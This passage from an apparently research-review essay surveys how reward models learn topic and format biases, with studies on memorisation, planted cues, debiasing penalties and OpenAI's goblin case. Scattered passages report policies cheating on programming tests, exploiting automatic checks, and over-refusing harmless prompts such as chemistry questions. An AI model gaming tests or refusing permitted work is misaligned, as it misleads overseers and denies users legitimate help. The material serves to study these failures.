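Results from trained reward models also support the second step. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels from a smaller model, using HelpSteer3 prompts. It was slightly more accurate than the smaller model on new HelpSteer3 pairs but 2.6 percentage points less accurate on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, although both datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answer style, so different standards of helpfulness may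 explain only part of the drop.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose one dataset contains requests for fiction and another contains an equal number of questions about chemistry. Every pair has one helpful answer and one refusal. The fiction labellers prefer the helpful answer 80% of the time, and the chemistry labellers prefer the refusal 80% of the time.

A reward model that ignores the subject of a prompt has to give refusals the same lead on every prompt. The best such lead is zero, which gives an average loss of 0.69. If the model instead gives refusals a lead of −1.39 on fiction and +1.39 on chemistry, its predictions match the data on both subjects and the loss falls to 0.50. It may then also favour refusing harmless chemistry questions, such as a pupil asking why iron rusts.

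A domain-dependent criterion might be partly justified here, because more questions about chemistry than about fiction are dangerous. If both datasets had contained the same mix of fiction and chemistry, the subject would not have predicted the labels, and using it would not have reduced the loss. The reward model could still have distinguished the datasets by something else, such as the style of the answers.

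Movva and colleagues suggest that pooling might instead make conflicting preferences partly cancel out, leaving a compromise that matches neither group. This seems more likely when the sources are hard to tell apart.

### What reward models memorise

The indirect evidence for the third step comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, first released in July 2026. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. They measured

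memorisation = average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not.

If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance after training on the pair and 60% without training on it, memorisation is 0.3. Verhoeven and colleagues then used 84 features of each answer, along with information about the users and language models, to predict which pairs the reward models would memorise.

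In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward model's input doesn't include the names of these models, so it can only identify them by their style. On unfamiliar pairs, it tended to favour the style of models that people usually liked. When people had preferred an answer by a less popular model, it often ranked the pair incorrectly unless that pair had been in its training data.

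In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the answers, so this clue was missing. The reward models did much worse there on unfamiliar pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected. Alternatively, this group's preferences may be harder to predict from other people's choices.

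These results suggest that reward models can pick up signs of where a pair came from, but they don't show that topic is one of those signs. The less-educated group discussed much the same topics as everyone else, so topic can't explain that result. When Verhoeven and colleagues looked for features with a sparse autoencoder, topic helped distinguish pairs with different levels of memorisation in Community Alignment, but they found the differences in that dataset hard to interpret.

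One finding counts against the fifth step. The reward models readily learned that people prefer answers that comply, and applied this to new pairs, but they usually had to memorise the pairs in which people had preferred a refusal. A reward model that memorises refusals may not apply the stricter standard to new prompts on the same subject, and might favour compliance on a dangerous question it had never seen.

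Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. They held each pair out only five times, which makes the estimates noisy, although a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. They also trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on new pairs was best after one. The extra passes make memorisation easier to study but probably exaggerate how much of it occurs in normal training.

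### Relabelling Arena votes

Each feature points to particular pairs, so a developer can change the labels on those pairs and train again. Movva and colleagues did this with the Arena feature for refusals. They ranked pairs by the strength of the feature, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset.

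With the original votes, the reward model chose the right answer on 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels swapped, it chose the right answer on 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the 95% interval of the original result, though a small loss may have gone undetected.

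The experiment changed only the labels, so it is good evidence that these votes affected how the reward model scores safety prompts. It is much weaker evidence that the new reward model detects danger, because a general preference for refusing would also raise the score on those prompts. *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals in this part of the benchmark were almost always in the preferred answer, so a reward model could improve its score just by favouring apologies. Movva and colleagues did not test whether the new reward model encourages over-refusal.

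Even after relabelling, the reward model was far less accurate on these prompts than the leading reward models. Swapping a label is a stronger change than deleting the pair, because it teaches the model the opposite preference. Training without those 1,000 pairs would show how much of the gain came from removing the voters' preference and how much from adding a preference for refusals.

Arena also uses these votes to rank language models by Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

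## Training experiments with a planted topic cue

Researchers can test whether a model learns a connection between topic and label by arranging the training data so that the topic predicts the label, then testing the trained model on data where it doesn't. Surveys of preference data can only show that a topic and a label tend to go together. The same experiments can test a method for correcting the bias, because the researchers know which cue it has to remove.

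### Reviews in which food means praise

Zhou, Xu and colleagues developed the basic design in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023), using reviews of restaurants, films and shoes. They used human labels or ChatGPT to mark which reviews mentioned a concept, such as food, price or music. If most reviews mentioning food were positive, they deleted the negative ones, so a classifier trained on the rest could learn to label any review that mentioned food as positive.

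Their bias measure compares accuracy with and without the concept:

bias = (a₁ with the concept − a₁ without it) − (a₀ with the concept − a₀ without it),

where a₁ is the accuracy on positive reviews and a₀ the accuracy on negative ones. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of positive reviews that mention food and 85% of other positive reviews, but only 70% of negative reviews that mention food and 90% of other negative ones. The bias is 10 − (−20) = 30 points towards "positive". A negative value would mean that mentions of food push the classifier towards "negative".

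Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned such reviews into preference pairs in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In each pair, the prompt is a question about whether a review is positive or negative, the preferred answer is the correct label, and the rejected answer is the incorrect one. In the Yelp reviews, for example, they linked every positive review to food. They trained Llama 3 8B on the correct labels, built reward models from it, and used PPO to train policies on the rewards.

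The concept appears in the prompt, and the answers are always the same two words. A prompt offset would cancel when the two answers are compared, so the planted bias is a criterion that depends on the domain. The reward model favours the answer "positive" when the review mentions food.

### A penalty for scores that depend on the concept

A reward model has **counterfactual invariance** to an attribute if changing the attribute never changes the score:

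r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the attribute had the value z. Both members of every counterfactual pair then get the same score. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the definition for text classifiers. Since researchers rarely have such pairs, Veitch and colleagues derived weaker conditions that they could check on ordinary data. One is that the score should be statistically independent of the attribute.

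Wang and colleagues add a penalty for breaking this condition:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′).

The groups here are reviews with and without the concept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It finds the function, from a chosen family, whose average differs most between the two groups, and squares that difference. Because the function can vary, MMD can detect differences in spread as well as in the mean.

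The unconditional penalty compares all the scores in one group with all the scores in the other. The conditional penalty compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones. Suppose preferred answers score 2 and rejected ones score 0, and labellers prefer 80% of the answers that mention drug interactions but only 40% of the others. The group averages are then 1.6 and 0.8. The unconditional penalty pushes these averages together, even if the answers that mention drug interactions really are better. The conditional penalty is already zero, so it doesn't reduce the gap, even if labellers preferred more of those answers only because of the mention.

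The right version depends on how the attribute and the label became linked. Veitch and colleagues show that the unconditional version applies when the text determines the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute. The conditional version applies when the label shapes the text, as a reviewer's opinion shapes a review, and can also apply when the link comes from how the data was selected. In one of their tests on product reviews, the wrong penalty made a classifier more sensitive to irrelevant edits.

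The conditional penalty is therefore the appropriate one for the filtered reviews. It is also stricter than the other penalty here. Every review supplies one preferred and one rejected answer, so if the scores match within each kind of answer, they also match overall.

The table averages Wang and colleagues' results over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias. Accuracy is the average for reviews with and without the concept.

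| Reviews | Bias, no penalty | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| IMDB films | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 63% | 62% | 83% |

The Yelp results are the most convincing, since bias almost disappeared and accuracy rose. On IMDB, the conditional penalty brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a policy that guesses would also show no bias.

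Concept bias may not explain all of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a far smaller model, on filtered IMDB reviews and got accuracies of 89% to 91%. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained without a penalty reached only 74%, so something else probably went wrong in its training, and the penalty may have partly fixed that. It is also unclear why the policy leaned towards "negative", by 15.5 points for service on Yelp and 20.9 points for acting on IMDB, when a link between a concept and positive reviews should push it towards "positive". Because the starting model had already learned from the same filtered reviews, the results don't show how much of the bias came from the reward model.

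The penalty also can't guarantee invariance in theory because, as Veitch and colleagues stress, their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose every training review that mentions food is positive, every other review is negative, and a reward model checks only for food. It gives +2 to the right answer and −2 to the wrong one on every training pair. Food reviews and other reviews then have identical score distributions, both overall and within right and wrong answers separately, so both penalties are zero. But the model would still score the wrong answer higher for any complaint about a meal.

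On a mixture of subjects, the unconditional penalty would also even out the average scores between subjects. This would erase the kind of real quality differences that helped reward models select better answers in *Poolwise*'s matched training runs.

### Removing the concept before scoring

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the review experiment that comes close to this extreme case. In their training data, positive shoe reviews were about colour and negative ones were about size. They varied this link between topic and sentiment in the test data, from fully intact to fully reversed, and recorded each reward model's lowest accuracy.

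An ordinary reward model fell to 31%, worse than the 49% from random scores, because it followed the cue when the cue was wrong. Wang and colleagues' penalty raised the figure only to 34%. The gap in theory may help explain the small improvement. These reward models were also small networks built on BERT, an early language model, so the penalty might work better in a larger one.

Ng and colleagues' own method reached 60%. It removes information about the concept before the reward model sees the text. In the first stage, an autoencoder compresses each prompt and answer into two sets of numbers. One set can vary with the concept, and training pushes the other to be independent of it. The loss is

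reconstruction error + β · (distance from the expected distribution) + λ · (dependence of the second set on the concept).

In the second stage, a reward model learns from the preference pairs using only the second set.

They prove that the second set captures everything in the text that is unrelated to the concept, up to a reversible transformation, under these assumptions:

- A reversible process generates the text from a set of hidden factors.
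- The factors worth keeping are statistically independent of the concept.
- The concept has a rich enough influence on the remaining factors. Any event that depends on them must become more or less likely for at least two values of the concept.

In a test on artificial data that met these conditions, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average R-squared of 0.83.

The shoe reviews don't meet the second condition, because the planted link makes a review's sentiment depend on its concept. If the autoencoder is trained on the same filtered reviews, the guarantee doesn't ensure that it keeps sentiment, the only thing the reward model needs. This may be why the method reached only 60% on an easy task. Real subjects could cause the same problem. If medical answers in a dataset are better on average than cooking answers, removing the subject may also remove some information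 about quality.

A further comparison suggests that the split accounted for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. A reward model that used both sets of numbers already reached 55%, so most of the rise from 31% came from compressing the text. But the split clearly reduced average bias, from 42 percentage points to 15.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody has labelled the concept. The result relies on differences between labellers. It assumes that each labeller's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, that every labeller uses all the legitimate factors, and that no spurious factor influences every labeller. A dislike of answers about sustainability might qualify as spurious, since some labellers in Community Alignment favoured such answers. But the method would treat a bias shared by every labeller as part of quality. Ng and colleagues did not test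 this version on text.

### A rule that works for one food category

The planted cue can also be in the answer. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) gave a reward model lists of five foods and trained it to prefer the one that didn't belong. If the training lists always contain four fruits and one other food, the rules "pick the odd one out" and "pick whatever isn't a fruit" fit the labels equally well. The second rule is an answer-topic effect, because it lowers the score of any answer that names a fruit.

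Wu and Choudhury trained on one of five categories (desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks) and tested on another, for all 20 combinations. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A strict "not a fruit" rule would be right 15% of the time on lists of snacks (0.75 × 20%). It always gets the answer wrong when the odd one out is a fruit, which is the case in a quarter of these lists, and does no better than guessing on the rest.

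The reward models averaged 32%, so they had usually learned something better than the strict rule. Seven of the 20 combinations scored between 17% and 25%, and training on fruits and testing on snacks gave 9%. A reward model trained on vegetables was right on 71% of the fruit lists. Fruits and vegetables are similar, so a reward model that prefers whatever is least like a vegetable would often pick the odd one out among fruits too.

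Wu and Choudhury's correction, DIAL, uses unlabelled examples from the new category. It adds a second output, called a critic, to the language model inside the reward model. The critic learns to tell the internal representations of the two categories apart, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. At the same time, the usual Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to rank the labelled answers. If fruits and snacks have similar internal representations, the reward model can no longer use the rule "not a fruit", but it may still be able to use the contrast between four similar items and one different item.

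The theoretical argument is a bound on the error in the new domain:

new-domain error ≤ labelled-domain error + (K / 2) · W,

where K limits how quickly the score can change as the text changes, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of texts into the other. DIAL tries to reduce both terms on the right. It improved accuracy in all 20 combinations and raised the average to 56%, though individual results still ranged from 39% to 76%.

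The bound has no term for differences in standards between domains. If DIAL made questions about sprained ankles indistinguishable from questions about bread dough, the reward model could no longer favour caution only for the sprained ankle questions, even though many developers would want it to.

Matching distributions can also cause errors when answer quality differs between domains. Suppose half of the labelled cooking answers are good, but 80% of the unlabelled medical answers are. To match the two distributions, the language model would have to represent some good medical answers like bad cooking answers.

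Wu and Choudhury describe another failure. If the training lists contain fruits with one vegetable and the new lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the model can align the two categories and still learn only "not a fruit". They suggest using more varied unlabelled data.

DIAL is safest when the domains differ in form but answers are judged by the same standard. When it used English preferences to score answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. It helped less when the domain changed from short argument fragments to full student essays, where the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

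### Answers taken from other prompts

The corrections above need either a label for the concept or examples from the new domain. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use only the original preference pairs. They divide the causes of a label into a contextual signal (how well each answer meets the needs of the prompt) and artifacts (properties of the answers alone, such as length or bold text). In ordinary data, both answers were written for the prompt. If the better answer is usually longer, the labels don't show whether quality or length mattered.

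Their solution is to add answers written for other prompts, using two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected answers contain bold text. Under the first rule, both the preferred and the rejected answer to a prompt beat any answer written for another prompt, so bold text appears in half of the winners and half of the losers and no longer predicts the label. The second rule acts more directly on topic by labeling two answers from other prompts a tie. If a question about roses is paired with an answer about astronomy and one about football, any bonus the reward model gives astronomy increases the loss. Ordinary pairs rarely compare answers on two different subjects. The ties have much the same aim as choosing pairs with small prompt-free gaps.

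Liu and colleagues prove that artifacts can't affect the label if all the data follow their causal rules. In practice, the correction dilutes a bias without fully removing it, because the original pairs stay in the data and keep whatever correlations they had. The team began with 700,000 pairs and could have added 14 for each. They scored a random half of these candidates with an ordinary reward model and kept those it had judged poorly. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs, about 29% of them original.

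The method also does little to correct two of the three kinds of topic effect. Each added comparison uses a single prompt, so offsets still cancel. If a reward model scores refusals higher whenever a prompt contains the word "kill", the added pairs rarely counter this, because they mostly train the model to recognise answers that belong to the prompt. In the review experiment, the rules would also produce wrong labels, since a "positive" answer borrowed from another review may be correct for the current one too.

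Refusals are a similar problem, because a polite refusal taken from elsewhere may suit a dangerous request better than a harmful answer written for it, yet under the first rule the harmful answer wins. Accuracy on RewardBench still rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety prompts and from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat prompts, but it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

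Researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They also added the phrase to some new answers at random and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with borrowed answers chose answers with the phrase less often. This is good evidence about a fixed phrase, but the researchers did not plant a preference for a topic. Leaving out the ties, which are the part most relevant to topic, made little difference to the quality of the trained policies.

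Later methods vary this idea. Lu and colleagues distinguish corrections that weaken the influence of irrelevant attributes, such as RRM, from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. They put *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) in the second group because it creates training answers by changing attributes that should affect the score. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses tied pairs by estimating how much each one would change a model's reliance on spurious features.

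### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that less than 1% of biased data can give a reward model a strong preference for a format. They did not test topic. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed every pair containing the format they were testing, and added a few in which the answers were the same except that the preferred one had the format.

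| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The researchers added only about 100 to 500 pairs. But they had removed all the other pairs with lists or bold text, so the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about these formats, and they all favoured the same side. A topic's effect may therefore depend on the share of pairs mentioning it that favour one side, rather than on the topic's share of the whole dataset. A few one-sided pairs could likewise be the model's only evidence about a subject that appears in just one small source.

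Planting a topic bias would probably take more examples than planting a format bias, because bold text uses the same symbols every time, while a reward model has to recognise chemistry from many different words. Removing the biased pairs is also harder for a topic. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists from an unfiltered dataset, they lost 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model was less accurate. Deleting every pair about medicine would leave a reward model with no medical preferences to learn from.

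### How planted cues compare with real mixtures

Planted cues are usually much more reliable than real ones. In the shoe reviews, the concept predicted the label every time. Answers that emphasised sustainability, one of the strongest subject cues in the surveyed datasets, lost only about two-thirds of the time. If sustainability alone explained those results, a penalty of log(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ 0.7 points would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. For a cue that is right 80% of the time, the best value would be 1.4 points. For a perfect cue, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so training can keep increasing that difference. Experiments with perfect cues therefore show that a reward model can learn a topic bias, but they probably exaggerate its size.

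Weaker cues may sometimes have almost no effect. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to search unnecessarily when a prompt contained a marker. The habit was strong when at least 80% of the training examples with the marker required a search, and it largely disappeared at 70% or less. However, these agents were policies trained with reinforcement learning. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the cue's effect increases gradually, without a threshold.

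A reward model can also depend on a cue without doing worse on an ordinary test. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained language models on questions with an annotation that usually marked the right option. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more often the models followed it when it was wrong, but their accuracy on a common-sense test without the annotation stayed high.

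Some real datasets already link concepts to labels strongly enough to bias a classifier. Zhou and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on the unfiltered reviews and found a bias of 12.1 points for music in film reviews and 11.6 for style in shoe reviews. Filtering the reviews to plant a perfect cue changed these figures only modestly, to 8.3 and 13.7, but raised the bias for colour from 1.4 to 15.0. These results are for sentiment classifiers, but they make it plausible that ordinary preference data could teach a reward model similar biases.

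A greater difficulty with a real training mixture is that developers may not know which topic to correct for. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a correction in which the training prompt tells a language model to use the planted cue, for example by rating reviews higher if they mention a restaurant's ambiance. When tested without that instruction, the model relied on the cue much less. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

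In their experiment closest to a real mixture, Wang and colleagues planted no cue and tested their penalty on 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mentioned age, gender, race or similar attributes. The trained policies then made decisions about people whose names hinted at their race and gender. Average discrimination fell from 0.224 without a penalty to 0.158 with the conditional version and 0.107 with the unconditional one, while the general quality of answers, as judged by GPT-4o, changed little. The unconditional penalty may have worked better here because the bias came from the labellers' own preferences rather than from filtering, but the researchers couldn't check its source in unplanted data.

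## What happens to models trained on these rewards

A bias in a reward model matters most when it changes what a policy writes. There is less evidence of this than of biased scores, because researchers need one training run to see the effect and a second run without the bias to confirm the cause. One clear case is an early OpenAI policy that refused every harmless prompt. The best-documented case in a released product involves a model's references to goblins. The fine-tuning test in *Poolwise*, however, detected no difference between two filters.

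### A reward for nerdiness that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. The company first measured this in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one a few months later.

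Investigators then noticed that the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and passionate about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By these figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that setting.

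To find the cause, the investigators compared answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. A prompt offset cancels when answers to the same task are compared, so this pattern looks like an answer-topic effect, though a narrow one, since a goblin metaphor in an answer about databases mentions a creature without changing the subject.

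OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions also became more common without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training, though the absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.06% of other answers, the behavior would have spread, but the increase in percentage points would be 100 times as large in Nerdy answers.

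OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, some playful answers contain the creature words, and the policy starts to write those words more often. Developers then use the policy's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the words even where no reward favours them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. After investigating further, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

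OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did with the setting off, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

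### What an audit without released data can show

OpenAI could examine training outputs, reward scores and user traffic that no outsider can see, but it published no data and did not report the size of the score differences or the number of datasets. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1% of the time.

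That calculation overstates the evidence if the investigators checked many reward signals and reported the one that stood out. With 50 signals, chance would produce at least one such result about half the time. But the signal that stood out belonged to the same personality that dominated the goblin mentions in user traffic, and coincidence is a poor explanation for both.

The audit is weaker evidence that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Scoring a counterfactual pair, in which the second answer replaces the goblin with an equally playful metaphor, would settle this. The distinction matters less for the policy, because reinforcement learning makes every word in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy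 reward came from a model trained on preference pairs or from a language model with written instructions, so the case cannot show which kind of reward is more prone to the problem.

The evidence doesn't include a second training run without the Nerdy reward. The fall in mentions after March can't substitute for one, because OpenAI attributes that fall to removing the Nerdy setting from the product. The goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 are better evidence for the feedback loop, but other changes between the two models could have contributed to them.

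People outside OpenAI confirmed the habit but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post published before OpenAI's explanation, reproduces a statement from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that its own traffic showed GPT models' use of such words over time. In quick tests reported in the post, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post presents these results as evidence against an effect of human feedback. However, a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred would be absent from ten answers about 90% of the time, and one-word replies are too short to contain a metaphor.

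### How far a rewarded word spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the spread of goblins under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They then measured

narrowness = goblin rate under the training prompt − average goblin rate under other prompts.

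After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under other prompts, so the habit carried over to other prompts almost fully. With a "Playful Mentor" training prompt, the difference between the two rates was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default character. They measured this closeness for 15 system prompts by averaging the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing the result with the average for no system prompt. Across four trained behaviours, prompts further from the default produced narrower habits, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

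This fits OpenAI's figures fairly well. The Nerdy prompt resembles "Playful Mentor", and most mentions of goblins stayed in Nerdy responses. The reused answers may have done more to spread goblins to other responses, particularly if OpenAI fine-tuned on them without the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its account which prompts accompanied them.

Earlier training also affected how widely a habit spread. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the same habit under other prompts. Narrowness in the second stage averaged 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Flattery also spread more widely after goblin training, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4. Companies usually train a model in several stages, so a habit learned early could make later personality training harder to contain.

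They also found a way to confine the habit. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the model's answers without a system prompt drifted from those of the original model:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + distance between the original and new answer distributions under the default prompt.

Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64%. Replaying the original model's answers during training worked about as well.

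These goblin experiments used supervised examples, so they show how a learned topic spreads but not how a reward first produces it. The reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper concerned cheating on programming tests. Ordinary training produced cheating in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt, even though the reward applied under only one of those prompts. A similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the accuracy gain.

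*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of small models, suggests one reason why a rewarded shortcut might spread more easily than a correct answer. It examined how an update on one prompt affects others, and found almost no overlap between correct answers to different prompts, but did find overlap when the same shortcut worked on all of them. By analogy, learning to fix one database query may do little for a question about roses, but either answer can mention a goblin. The study concerns exploits of automatic checks, and sharing between prompts could suppress an exploit as well as amplify it.

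Improvements from training also generalize unevenly across models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness in the open model GPT-OSS-20B and saw improvements in domains left out of training. Two other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve. The study covers traits rather than topics, but its results are a reason not to assume that a reward's effects will spread equally far in every model.

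### The model that ended every story with a wedding

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the pseudonymous researcher janus published in November 2022, retells a more extreme anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the policy continued ended up describing a wedding party.

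The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

A likely explanation is that the reward model gave weddings a higher probability of being positive than other happy events. As with the astronomy and football sentences, a weak penalty for departing from the starting model could then make weddings common, even if the starting model almost never wrote about them. Suppose the starting model would write a wedding in one continuation out of 10,000, and a wedding scores one point more than anything else. With a penalty weight β of 1, the odds rise by a factor of e, to about 3 in 10,000. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and weddings appear in 69% of continuations.

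The anecdote is weak evidence. Janus introduces it as "something like this", and it comes with no transcripts, reward scores or counts. Christiano said that the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so nobody knows whether other kinds of prompts would also have led to weddings. In a published experiment, OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages with positive sentiment, using human choices among four samples. The task sounds similar, but nothing establishes that the wedding policy came from that work.

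The goblin and wedding cases both concern what a policy writes about. In the goblin case, OpenAI counted the words and traced them to a reward. The wedding case is more extreme, but the evidence for it is a recollection. Other research on trained policies is better controlled, but most of it studies something other than topic.

### Learning the offset and subtracting it

The closest study to a correction for prompt offsets, *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), is about format. It considers a dataset in which all answers to article requests are articles and all answers to advertisement requests are advertisements. A bonus for articles would then cancel in every training pair, as a topic bonus does when both answers share a subject. It would matter only when a policy answered a request for an advertisement with an article.

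Researchers collected 50,000 prompt-answer pairs covering 20 formats and trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B. The model gave technology articles much higher scores than other formats. In one example, for a prompt requesting a short advertising phrase about healthy eating, it scored a technology article −3.01 and an actual advertisement −3.15.

Their correction adds a second output to the reward model, C(x), which reads only the prompt and learns to predict the average score of its answers. The training loss becomes

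Bradley-Terry loss + η · {[r(x, y₊) − C(x)]² + [r(x, y₋) − C(x)]²},

where η is a small weight, usually 0.05. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives r(x, y) − C(x).

With the correction, the advertisement correctly scored higher than the article, at −4.19 against −5.76. The subtraction shifts both scores equally, so it can't have changed their order. The extra term in the loss must have changed what the reward model learned, though how is less clear. When C(x) lies midway between two scores, the term equals half the squared gap between them. It is 0.5 for scores of 4 and 3 but 12.5 for scores of 6 and 1, so it also discourages the reward model from scoring good answers much higher than bad ones.

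This may help explain why the correction lowered accuracy on parts of a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 74.0% on ordinary chat and from 41.9% to 34.4% on difficult chat, although it rose by about three points each on safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces accuracy somewhat.

They then trained policies with PPO and tested them on general knowledge (MMLU), reading (DROP), difficult reasoning (BBH), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10).

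| Reward used in training | MMLU | DROP | BBH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.8 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 36.6 | 3.09 |
| Prompt correction | 43.8 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 2.98 |
| Length correction | 42.3 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 3.12 |
| Joint prompt and length correction | 45.9 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 3.67 |

The prompt correction alone gave mixed results, and the joint version did best overall. None of these tests measured how often a policy writes in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues report that, while building commercial products, they saw policies drift towards one format, but they give no figures. The only measured evidence for a format bias is therefore in the reward model's rankings.

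### Uneven results from correct rewards

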